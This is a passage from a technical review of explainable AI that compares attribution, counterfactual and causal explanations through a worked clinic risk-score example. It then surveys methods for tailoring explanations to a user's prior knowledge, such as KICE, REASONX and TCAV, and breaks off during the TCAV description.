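# Fitting AI Explanations to Their Audience with Prior Knowledge, and Making Them Causal

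## What explanation methods produce, and what the question asks

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that aims to explain why a model gave a particular output. A model is a function that a computer has fitted to data, such as a network that labels photographs or a formula that scores patients. Many models contain millions of fitted numbers, and a person can learn very little from reading them. Researchers therefore often compute an explanation for a finished model without changing it. This is usually called a post-hoc explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal field to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The European Union adopted its data protection regulation, the GDPR, in the same year, which gave companies a legal reason to care about explanations.

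Many post-hoc explanations are attributions, which give each input feature a score meant to show how much it contributed to one output. A saliency map is an attribution over the pixels of an image or the words of a text, shown as a heatmap. Critics often complain that the scores may be in terms that the audience (the people who need the explanation) cannot use, and that they may reflect correlation when the reader wants a cause. Prior knowledge, meaning information from outside the model and its training data, is a proposed remedy for both problems.

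### A patient and a risk score

A small invented example makes the difficulties concrete. A clinic records exercise (x1), weight (x2) and blood glucose (x3) for each patient. All three are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The features arise like this:

x2 = −0.8·x1 + noise

x3 = 0.5·x2 + noise

People who exercise more tend to weigh less, and heavier people tend to have more glucose in their blood. The clinic's risk model is f = 0.4·x2 + 0.6·x3, where x2 is weight and x3 is glucose, and it flags any patient whose score exceeds 0.5. One patient with little exercise, high weight and high glucose has the values (−1, 1, 1), so the model gives a score of 1.0 and flags the patient. The model does not use exercise (x1) as an input, but exercise affects both weight and glucose.

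### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest attribution is a derivative. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took an image classifier, an image and a class, and computed how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every pixel. They kept the largest magnitude across the colour channels and displayed the result as a heatmap, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change moves the score most. The maps carried information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to enter a 2013 contest for locating objects, with a network trained only on image labels, and had 46.4% error. The winner, which was not restricted to image labels, had 29.9%.

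A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this can go badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that x alone produced. Their repair, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for absence (a black image, say), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

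$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A feature that F does not depend on gets a score of exactly zero.

Changing the baseline can change the attribution scores even when the model and prediction stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the model x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, each feature gets 1/2. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the scores are 0 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated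 Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of axioms that do single it out within a stated class of methods, though these axioms don't determine which baseline a user should choose.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which treats the model as a black box and needs no gradients. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It removes random subsets of these parts and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a short linear formula to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation. In one test, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and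 LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone familiar with the two subjects can see that such words are a bad reason for classifying a post as one or the other.

Ribeiro and colleagues already wrote that interpretability depends on the audience. A specialist may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while a lay reader would prefer a few weighted features. They suggested that explanations could show more features to users who can handle more, but they used a constant number in their experiments.

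Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods share one form, a base value plus a number per feature. They proved that only one choice of numbers in that form meets three conditions. The numbers must sum to the output, absent features must get nothing, and a feature must not lose credit when a changed model makes its contribution larger. These numbers are Shapley values, a 1953 idea from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and the method's name is SHAP:

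$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all d features, S is a group that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The bracket is the change in expected output when feature i joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φ is the average change from adding feature i, taken over all orderings. Computing φ exactly requires v for all 2^d groups, so software usually approximates it. The scores also depend on how a missing feature is defined. When features correlate, observing the values of the features in S gives different scores from setting them.

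Shapley values and integrated gradients can give different results without either being wrong. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, that would have received a different output. It contains no scores. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) searches for such an input by holding the model fixed and adjusting the input to minimise the gap between the model's output and the desired one plus the distance from the original input. The distance sums the changes in each feature, divided by that feature's typical spread, and so favours changing only a few features. On a diabetes data set with eight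 variables, one woman's explanation was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. The search still needed some outside knowledge. On law-school data, where race was coded as 0 or 1, early runs proposed values such as −0.3, and the researchers had to restrict the search to those two codes.

For the flagged patient, the methods give these results:

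| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Result (exercise, weight, glucose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Derivatives at the input | A magnitude per feature | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives along a path, and a baseline | A signed score per feature | 0, 0.4, 0.6, with the average patient as baseline |
| LIME | Outputs for altered copies | Coefficients of a short linear formula | 0, 0.4, 0.6, if "off" means average |
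| SHAP | Outputs for groups of features, and a rule for missing ones | A signed score per feature | 0, 0.4, 0.6, if the features count as independent |
| Counterfactual | A target output and a distance | An altered input | Glucose 0.16 in place of 1, the rest unchanged |

The four attributions agree because the model is linear, the average patient is at zero, and this patient's weight and glucose both equal 1. Attributions agree less on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The counterfactual changes glucose because glucose has the larger coefficient, and none of the five explanations gives exercise any role.

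### Setting a variable

Zero is the correct score for exercise if the question is which inputs the formula uses. That score looks odd to anyone who knows that exercise affects weight, and causal models offer a way to explain why.

The equations for weight and glucose form a structural causal model, a set of equations that define how each variable is produced from its causes and noise. A causal graph shows the same relationships as arrows, exercise → weight → glucose. The relationships run only in the direction of the arrows, so changing exercise changes weight, but not the reverse.

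An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x and cuts it off from its usual causes. This patient's noise terms, the amounts the equations leave unexplained, are 0.2 for weight and 0.5 for glucose. Applying do(exercise = 0) with the same noise lowers weight to 0.2, glucose to 0.6, and the risk score to 0.44, which is under the threshold. So the patient could remove the flag by exercising an average amount, even though every attribution to exercise was zero.

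That calculation was easy because the example came with its equations, which data alone may not reveal. Suppose some of the patients take a steroid that raises both weight and glucose. The drug is then a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. If the drug fully explained the correlation, a slimming programme would not lower glucose, however strong the correlation. Afroogh and colleagues list other sources of such correlations, including reverse causation and selection bias (where both variables affect which cases end up in the data).

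### One word, two targets

"What caused the flag?" can be a question about what made the model give this output, or about what would change the patient's real outcome, such as whether they develop diabetes. The formula f is enough to answer the question about the model, at least as far back as the model's inputs, but not the question about the patient. For example, skipping meals before the blood test may lower the patient's glucose reading, and with it the score, without changing their risk of disease.

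Recent papers use "causal" for both. Sarpong and Commey define a causal feature effect as the change in the *prediction* under an outside intervention on a feature. *FADO* (2026), a method for tabular data, estimates the average change in the *outcome* under such an intervention. Either approach could produce a ranked list of features labelled "causal", and the two lists could differ completely. The exercise calculation falls between the two. It concerns the model's output, but exercise affects that output through changes in the patient's body, so the calculation requires the causal graph as well as f.

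A feature's predictive importance can differ from its causal effect. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal attribution score, notes that a feature can predict an outcome well because it is a proxy, a confounder or an after-effect, even though changing it would not change the outcome. A real cause can also get little predictive importance, as exercise does here. Afroogh and colleagues add a stranger case, the suppressor variable. A loan model may use age only to subtract age-related variation from other features that do predict default. An attribution that marks age as important is then correct about the model, although age in this case has no relation to default.

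Afroogh and colleagues say that XAI by default "explains" the model and not the world, and that problems start when doctors or regulators read the output as a statement about the world. Their description of the default seems right, but one of their illustrations is less convincing. In a study of a language model that assigned protocols for brain scans, integrated gradients heatmaps highlighted words whose removal badly hurt the model's performance, while experts found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive concepts. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. However, the removal result suggests that the heatmaps may have been accurate about a model that relied on poor evidence.

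Counterfactual explanations have the same limit, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* acknowledges. The method uses no causal model of the world. "Glucose at 0.16 would have avoided the flag" is true of f regardless of what raises or lowers glucose in a body. The paper argues that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to lay people, and that a person can still use the statement to check the data for errors. It grants that an accurate causal model may help a doctor choose a treatment. This concession is significant because the patient in the example presumably wants to know what to do next.

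### Faithful and plausible

A reader can know an explanation's target without knowing whether the explanation is good. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two easily confused standards. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

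Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how researchers often compare a model's highlights with highlights drawn by people, or ask people directly. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as relative to the user's knowledge and biases, and warns that an unfaithful but plausible explanation can deceive.

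Faithfulness has no such direct test, because nobody can look up the correct explanation of a large network. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still notes that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A common proxy is to alter the top-scoring pixels and measure how far the output drops. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted it because the altered image may be unlike the training data, which could itself make the output drop. They turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a bad model or from the effects of altering the data.

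In the clinic, "the model flagged you because you don't exercise" would satisfy most patients. It is false as a description of the model, since exercise is not an input to f, but given the graph, it correctly identifies something that would lower the score. Any attempt to fit explanations to what people already know risks satisfying them with a false description of the model, because much of an explanation's plausibility comes from agreeing with what they know.

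### Prior knowledge as a remedy

In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) ranked explanation systems on levels from 0 to 4, with knowledge of the recipient entering at level 3 and dialogue at level 4. The idea that an explanation should suit its recipient is older. They cite a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman argued that a proper answer to why magnets repel depends on what the interviewer already knows. They consider saliency maps closer to debugging hints than to explanations.

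Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* that attribution methods can detect a correlation but do not show why a feature is relevant. Users must fill that gap from their own knowledge, which a lay user may not have. The paper surveys ways to supply that knowledge. Lamarr Institute's *Improving explainable Machine Learning through additional knowledge*, a plain-language account of the survey, gives the example of a program that marks an abnormal spot in a photograph of skin. A patient would need background knowledge that the mark does not convey.

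"Correlation" is slightly imprecise here. Exercise correlates with the risk score at about −0.64 across the clinic's patients, but all four attributions correctly give it zero because the model does not use it. The survey is right, though, that the scores leave out why the model came to rely more on glucose than on weight, and what any of this means for the patient.

Beckh and colleagues found knowledge entering at different places:

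- **The model.** Some recommender systems join users' histories to a graph of facts about the products, so that each recommendation follows a path a person can read.
- **The explanation method.** A counterfactual search can respect limits that the user states. The Lamarr Institute mentions a loan applicant who should never hear that a loan below zero would have won approval.
- **Training, by way of explanations.** Heatmaps had exposed an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. In skin-cancer images, coloured patches appeared beside the lesions in one class only. Researchers who knew the patches were irrelevant penalised the model during training for any importance it gave them.

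The knowledge was mostly human feedback or graphs of facts. Only two of the papers used logic rules, and none used simulations or differential equations, though the survey's selection of papers may, by its own account, have skewed these counts. There was little evidence that adding knowledge improved the explanations. Many papers never measured explanation quality, and the rest used no common measure, so the results don't show which kind of knowledge, or which entry point, works best. According to the survey, post-hoc explanations are also approximations, and adding a comprehensible source of knowledge does not make them faithful.

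The research directions that Beckh and colleagues listed as open in 2021 follow from those gaps. They called for explanation methods with a dedicated interface for adding context-specific knowledge, and for research on the precise effect of adding it. They also wanted ways to turn intuitive human feedback into more formal representations, and wanted developers to write down the prior knowledge they apply implicitly. The thesis of the conference version, *Harnessing Prior Knowledge for Explainable Machine Learning* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2023), is that prior knowledge makes explanations more accessible. Establishing this requires user studies, because accessibility depends on the reader.

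## Adding a user's knowledge to the search for an explanation

Counterfactual methods and LIME are both searches for the explanation that minimises some quantity. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, add the user's knowledge to the search as a second quantity to minimise:

$$e^* = \arg\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ \mathrm{agg}\bigl(\mathrm{penalty}_x(e),\ \mathrm{incompatibility}_x(e,E)\bigr)$$

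Here x is the input, 𝓔 is the set of candidate explanations, and E is what the user knows. The penalty is the quantity the method minimised before the user's knowledge was added. For a counterfactual, this is the distance from x. For a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one (such as LIME's formula), it is the disagreement between the two models. The incompatibility term measures how badly a candidate fits the user's knowledge, and agg combines it with the penalty into one number.

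Jeyasothy and colleagues mention the minimum, the maximum and a weighted average as possible choices for agg, and suggest that users could choose for themselves. With the maximum, an explanation has to do well on both terms. With the minimum, it only has to do well on one, so a perfectly familiar explanation could be selected even if it were very poor by the usual standard. A weighted sum, which they use, lets a gain on one term make up for some loss on the other.

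The framework also covers some older methods. Ustun, Spangher and Liu proposed counterfactuals for credit applicants that include only changes the applicant can make, which rules out becoming younger. In the framework's terms, the incompatibility is zero for a permitted change and very large for any other.

### Familiar features or new ones

In the simplest case, E is a list of features that the user knows. The search can either keep the number of unfamiliar features in an explanation low, so that the user gets an explanation in familiar terms, or keep the number of familiar features low, so that the user learns something new. For a patient who knows about exercise and weight, the first option favours an explanation about weight and the second favours one about glucose.

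Jeyasothy and colleagues say that familiar terms can increase the user's confidence in an explanation, while new ones can increase the user's knowledge. Confidence alone is a doubtful benefit, since a plausible explanation can be false. Which option is better depends on what the person wants, and a list of the features they know doesn't settle that. A doctor who already knows that weight matters, for example, may only want to hear about the other features. Jeyasothy and colleagues built and tested a method only for explanations in familiar terms.

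They also suggest that, for an expert, incompatibility could measure how far an explanation differs from the expert's understanding of the domain. This is riskier than using a list of features. If a model has learned something false, an accurate explanation of the model should conflict with the expert's beliefs. The search would then favour other explanations when the expert most needs the accurate one.

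### How KICE works

Their method is KICE (Knowledge Integration in Counterfactual Explanation). It looks for an input e that gets a different output and has the lowest cost:

$$\mathrm{cost}(e) = \lVert x-e\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i\notin E}(x_i-e_i)^2$$

The first term is the squared distance over all features. The second is λ times the squared distance over the unfamiliar features only. Changing an unfamiliar feature therefore adds 1 + λ times as much to the sum as the same change to a familiar one. With λ = 0 the user's knowledge has no effect, and a very large λ in practice prevents any change to unfamiliar features.

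KICE needs only the model's outputs. All points with the same cost ν lie on an ellipse around x, with radius √ν along familiar features and the shorter radius √(ν/(1+λ)) along unfamiliar ones. The algorithm draws random points inside a small ellipse and runs the model on each. If none of them changes the output, it draws new points from a thin layer just outside, where the cost is between ν and ν + ε, and it keeps adding layers until the model assigns a point to the other class. That point has approximately the lowest cost of any that changes the output, and the approximation improves with thinner layers and more points.

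The clinic's patient shows what λ does. This patient understands exercise and weight but not glucose, and the score has to fall from 1.0 to 0.5. Since f = 0.4·weight + 0.6·glucose, the two changes must satisfy 0.4·Δweight + 0.6·Δglucose = −0.5. The cheapest solutions are:

| Search | Change in exercise | Change in weight | Change in glucose | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0 | −0.385 | −0.577 | 0.48 |
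| λ = 4 | 0 | −0.862 | −0.259 | 0.81 |
| Familiar features only | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | 1.56 |

Even with λ = 0, this counterfactual differs from the one in the previous section, which changed only glucose, because squared distance favours several small changes over one large change.

All three rows bring the score to exactly 0.5, so all three are true of the model. The patient's knowledge only affects which one is chosen. The disadvantage is that the more familiar counterfactuals are further from the patient's current values, and a weight loss of 1.25 standard deviations would be hard to achieve.

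KICE never changes exercise, although the patient knows about it, because the model does not use it and changing it would only increase the distance. Jeyasothy and colleagues illustrate their aim with a similar patient. The first explanation offered is to lower blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and increase carbohydrate by 50 g, and the better one is to run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg. KICE could only produce the better explanation if exercise duration were one of the model's inputs. Otherwise, advice about exercise has to be based on the causal links from exercise to the inputs, which KICE does not represent.

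### What the experiments measured

Jeyasothy and colleagues tested KICE on three standard datasets: half-moons (artificial points in two crescents), Boston house prices (above or below $21,000) and breast cancer. The model was a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, with accuracies of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.93. They compared KICE with Growing Spheres, an existing method that ignores the user's knowledge, and with a strict search that changes only familiar features. The averages were:

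| Dataset | Method | Distance penalty | Incompatibility | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | Growing Spheres | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| | Strict | 1.48 | 0 | 1.48 |
| | KICE | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Boston | Growing Spheres | 1.48 | 0.70 | 3.57 |
| | Strict | 2.26 | 0 | 2.26 |
| | KICE | 1.72 | 0.13 | 2.12 |
| Breast cancer | Growing Spheres | 8.82 | 7.27 | 52.41 |
| | Strict | 22.42 | 0 | 22.42 |
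| | KICE | 10.74 | 1.25 | 18.24 |

On the breast cancer data, KICE reduced incompatibility by 83% compared with Growing Spheres, while the distance penalty rose by 22%. The strict search more than doubled the penalty. It also found no counterfactual for 20% of the half-moons cases and 11% of the breast cancer cases, and the averages exclude these failures. These results are a good argument for treating the user's knowledge as a soft preference rather than a hard rule.

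The combined cost is less informative because KICE is designed to minimise it. KICE has the lowest cost on every dataset, which mainly confirms that the search works. Jeyasothy and colleagues also chose λ for each dataset "to observe interesting results". They give the values as 4, 1 and 6, although the Boston costs in their table fit λ = 3.

Jeyasothy and colleagues simulated a user's knowledge instead of testing with real users. They trained a shallow decision tree on the same data and counted the features in the tree as familiar. This probably made the task easier than it would be with real people, because a decision tree picks features that predict the outcome well, and changing those features is likely to change the classifier's output too. A real patient may know mostly about things like exercise, which the model may not use. Tests with real users were left to future work, so the table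 doesn't measure whether people understand a KICE explanation better.

### When familiarity costs accuracy

Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2023) extend the approach to surrogate models in their journal article *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration*. They keep KICE and add KISM (Knowledge Integration in Surrogate Model), which is also for users whose knowledge is about the features of the data. They compare both methods with reference methods on benchmark datasets.

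KICE runs the model on every point it considers, so the counterfactual it returns does get the other output. A surrogate only approximates the model, so it can be wrong about the model's output, and a preference for familiar features can make the approximation worse.

Suppose the clinic fits a linear surrogate to the model's scores for all its patients. If the surrogate can use every feature, it recovers the true coefficients, 0.4 for weight and 0.6 for glucose. If glucose is excluded to fit the patient's knowledge, the best formula is 0.7·weight. Heavier patients tend to have higher glucose, so the coefficient for weight now includes part of glucose's effect. This formula accounts for about 64% of the variation in scores and would be easy for a patient to read, but it overstates the model's use of weight by three quarters.

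Anyone presenting a surrogate with a compatibility term therefore needs to report its fidelity (its agreement with the model) too. Otherwise the reader can't tell how much less accurate the familiar wording has made it.

### Ruling out impossible cases

Knowledge can also be about which inputs are possible. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of knowledge in formal explanations, which come with a logical guarantee. A "why" explanation is a set of features, none of them redundant, whose values are enough to fix the output whatever values the other features take. A "why not" explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the output if they were free to vary.

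These guarantees normally cover every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur, such as an unmarried husband. Yu and colleagues restrict them to inputs that obey a set of background rules φ. A set of features 𝒳 is then sufficient if

$$\forall x:\ \bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal{X}}(x_i=v_i)\ \rightarrow\ \bigl[\varphi(x)\rightarrow \tau(x)=c\bigr]$$

where v is the person's actual values, τ is the classifier and c is its output. In words, any input that matches the person on 𝒳 and obeys the rules must get the same output.

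One example is a small classifier for income. It predicts a high income for anyone married, a low income for any other man whose relationship is not "husband", and a high income for everyone else. For a separated man whose relationship is "not in family", the "why" explanation needs marital status, relationship and sex. Adding the rule that men who are not in a family are separated makes marital status redundant, because the other two features determine it.

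The rule has the opposite effect on the "why not" explanation. Without it, changing marital status to "married" is enough to change the output. The rule excludes married men who are not in a family, so relationship has to change as well. Yu and colleagues prove that any "why" explanation found without rules contains one that is sufficient with them, and that any "why not" explanation found with rules contains one that would have worked without them. This is because rules reduce the number of allowed cases, which makes it easier to guarantee an output but harder to find an allowed case that changes it.

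They extracted the rules automatically, using a solver to list short if–then rules that held without exception in the training data. The experiments covered 62 versions of 24 datasets and three types of model. On census income data, the smallest "why" explanations for a neural network shrank from 7.51 features to 3.00 on average, while the smallest "why not" explanations grew from 1.40 to 2.15. For boosted trees (many small decision trees combined) on loan data, the "why" explanations barely changed, from 1.99 features to 1.80.

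The shorter explanations are true if the rules are true. On held-out data the average rule was about 99% accurate, but there were nearly 2,000 rules per dataset on average, so a new case could easily break one. For example, the rule about men outside a family fails for a married man who lives apart from his wife, and the two-feature explanation then loses its guarantee. Yu and colleagues' algorithm addresses this by removing rules one at a time, checking whether the explanation still holds, and reporting the rules the explanation needs, so a reader who doubts one of those rules knows which part of the explanation to distrust.

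Even with perfect rules, a shortened explanation can mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses. The income classifier checks marital status first, but the two-feature explanation omits it. The explanation correctly identifies facts that are enough to determine the output for any person who could exist, but it doesn't list every input the model uses.

Background rules also change how often other methods' explanations count as correct. Yu and colleagues turned LIME and SHAP scores into sets of features and checked whether each set met the formal definition. For one type of model, SHAP's share of correct explanations rose from 49% to 92% when the check took the rules into account, and LIME's rose from 6% to 31%. The explanations were the same in both checks, but the rules excluded many of the counterexamples, so the improvement is only as trustworthy as the rules.

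Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness and call short explanations "presumably easier to interpret by humans", but they did not test that assumption on people.

### Letting the user state constraints

Yu and colleagues' method takes the knowledge from the data. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets users write it themselves as linear constraints. A user can require that birthplace stays the same, that age only increases, or that an amount in euros stays equal to 1.16 times the amount in dollars.

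REASONX works on decision trees. Each path through a tree is a list of inequalities that an input must satisfy, so the tree and the user's constraints have the same mathematical form. The program combines them, discards contradictory combinations, and returns the rest. It can also find the counterfactual closest to the original input. In one example, a tree puts an input in class 0 if x1 + x2 < 5 and in class 1 otherwise. To move the input (2, 2) to class 1 with x1 fixed, x2 must be at least 3. Every such value of x2 gives a counterfactual, and the closest is at x2 = 3.

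The trees can split on weighted sums, so a single split at 0.4·weight + 0.6·glucose = 0.5 represents the clinic's model. If the patient requires glucose to stay at 1, the answer is a weight of −0.25 or less, the same as in the strict search above. If the patient also requires weight to stay at or above the clinic's average of 0, there is no answer, because the score is then at least 0.6. KICE would have returned a compromise that changed glucose a little. For a patient with a firm limit, "no answer" is more useful than a compromise because it shows that no change within the limit would remove the flag.

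When the tree is itself the model being explained, such constraints only select among true explanations. But the model is often more complex, and the tree is then a surrogate that may disagree with it. On census income data, a tree of depth 3 agreed with a boosted-tree model on 92% of held-out cases. State and colleagues therefore check the regions that REASONX returns by drawing 10,000 points from a region, running the original model on them, and reporting the share with the expected output. In one example, the share was 99.8%. The points are spread evenly over the region, so the share among real people could differ.

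State and colleagues also compared REASONX with DiCE, an established counterfactual generator, using 100 census cases and no constraints. With the depth-3 tree, the nearest counterfactuals from REASONX were at an average distance of 0.065, against 0.82 to 1.04 for DiCE. DiCE always returned a result, while REASONX returned none in 4% of cases. The distance comparison somewhat favors REASONX, because its distances are measured to the surrogate's boundary, and a point just across that boundary may still get the old output from the original model.

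Writing constraints takes some skill, and the current interface is for Python developers. State and colleagues have not yet run a user study, and one open question they list is how easily people can express their knowledge as constraints.

### Weighting words by familiarity

KICE gives each feature the status of familiar or unfamiliar. Mahya and Fürnkranz (2025), in *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences*, use finer distinctions. Their method starts with if–then rules from a few trees of a random forest, and with a knowledge graph that links specific values to broader concepts, such as "PhD" to "higher education". Each user u has a weight w between 0 and 1 for each concept, according to how familiar or useful it is. The preference score of a rule r is the average over its conditions, where each condition c counts with the best-liked concept available for it:

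$$P_u(r)=\frac{1}{\mathrm{length}(r)}\sum_{c\in r}\ \max_{v\in \mathrm{anc}(c)} w_u(v)$$

The set anc(c) contains the concepts above the condition in the graph and, in the worked example, also the original value. The example rule covers people with a PhD who work more than 65 hours a week. A general reader gives 0.9 to "higher education" and 0.85 to "overtime", so the rule scores 0.875 with these broader terms. An expert prefers "PhD" (0.7) and the exact number of hours (0.9), for a score of 0.8. The method then merges candidate rules and keeps those whose preference score, multiplied by a measure of predictive quality, passes a threshold.

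On five datasets, the personalised rules matched their intended user better than the original rules did. For heart disease, the first user's match rose from 0.225 to 0.496, while accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.868. Accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset. However, the users were two sets of weights that ChatGPT produced when told to imagine being, for example, a cardiologist or a patient with no medical background. The match was also calculated from the same weights used to build the rules, so it was almost certain to improve.

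Here a user's knowledge can change what the explanation claims. One original rule predicts a low income for white women who run an incorporated business and have capital gains below 871.2. The personalised version replaces the business with "labor force" and the amount with "low". Almost everyone with a job is in the labour force, so the rule now describes a very large group instead of a small one. The accuracy figures don't show whether the rules are faithful to the forest, since they compare the rules with the true outcomes and not with the forest's outputs. Mahya and Fürnkranz warn that simplified or highly personalised explanations might hide important details or reinforce biases.

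An explanation can use broader concepts without misrepresenting the model. For example, "higher education" could be an accurate summary if the model treats every advanced degree alike, and concept-based methods try to test this kind of claim on the model itself. But a user's preference for a word is not evidence that the model makes the same distinction.

### Choosing realistic neighbours

LIME and similar methods rely on altered copies of an input, many of which are impossible. In *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) use expert knowledge to produce better copies. They work with LORE, which generates artificial neighbours of an input, labels them with the model's outputs, trains a small decision tree on them, and extracts if–then rules from the tree.

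They tried this on two random forests. The first classified three-hour stretches of fishing vessels' journeys into six types of movement, such as trawling or lying at anchor. Hard constraints ruled out impossible orderings of the speed statistics, such as a minimum above the median, and soft constraints made LORE vary some features more often than others. The second forest predicted COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces from the previous six weeks of infections and travel. Its soft constraints used probabilities estimated from the data to make abrupt jumps between weekly levels rare.

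For the vessels, the constraints reduced the average distance between neighbours and the original from 119.1 with random generation to 2.2, and brought the neighbours' distribution much closer to the training data. For COVID-19, however, the random neighbours were closer to the training data than the constrained ones, with a distance between the distributions of 0.38 against 1.75. Cappuccio and colleagues say that the COVID-19 data leave little room for variation and that no generator was clearly best.

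Cappuccio and colleagues had expected better neighbours to lead to better explanations, but this did not happen. In the vessel example, the tree shrank from 153 leaves to 3 and used two features instead of the random version's nine, so the rules became shorter. Yet they often found the rules inadequate, whichever generator they used. One COVID-19 rule predicted level c3 because the level had not been c3 two weeks before and had not been c4 six weeks before, so an epidemiologist would learn little from it. They think this happens because LORE builds its rules from the fewest conditions that separate the classes, without considering how the features depend on each other.

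The hard constraints seem fairly safe because they remove impossible inputs, much like the background rules of Yu and colleagues, and the model still labels every neighbour that remains. The soft constraints for the vessels are riskier. They came from decision trees trained to recognise each type of movement, and LORE varied the features in those trees more often. If the forest relied on some other feature, that feature would rarely change among the neighbours, and LORE could easily miss its effect. The horse classifier, for example, relied on a photographer's watermark. No expert on horses would have listed the watermark as an important feature, so a generator guided by that expert might hardly ever have removed it.

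Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that domain knowledge in the neighbours is "necessary but insufficient" for explanations that fit human reasoning. Their experiments support the claim that it is insufficient, but don't establish that it is necessary, because none of the generators, with or without the knowledge, reliably produced explanations that the researchers considered adequate.

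## Explaining in concepts the audience already has

A patient may already know the names of the clinic's inputs, such as weight and glucose, but an image classifier's inputs are pixels, and nobody has useful prior knowledge about a single pixel. A saliency map may highlight a zebra's flank, but the reader still has to guess whether the stripes, the colour or the shape mattered. Concept-based methods try to answer that question using concepts, which are properties that people have a word for, such as "striped". The prior knowledge usually takes the form of example images, since people can easily collect photographs of striped things even if they can't define stripes in terms of pixels.

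### How TCAV works

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It uses a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and leaves the network unchanged. The steps are:

1. Collect images that show the concept, and a set of random images. In one test, 30 images per concept were enough.
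2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each image x of the class in question, compute how fast the class score changes as the activations move in the direction v.
5. Report the fraction of those images for which the change is positive.

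In symbols, the sensitivity of one image and the TCAV score of a class are

$$S(x)=\nabla h_k\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)\cdot v,\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

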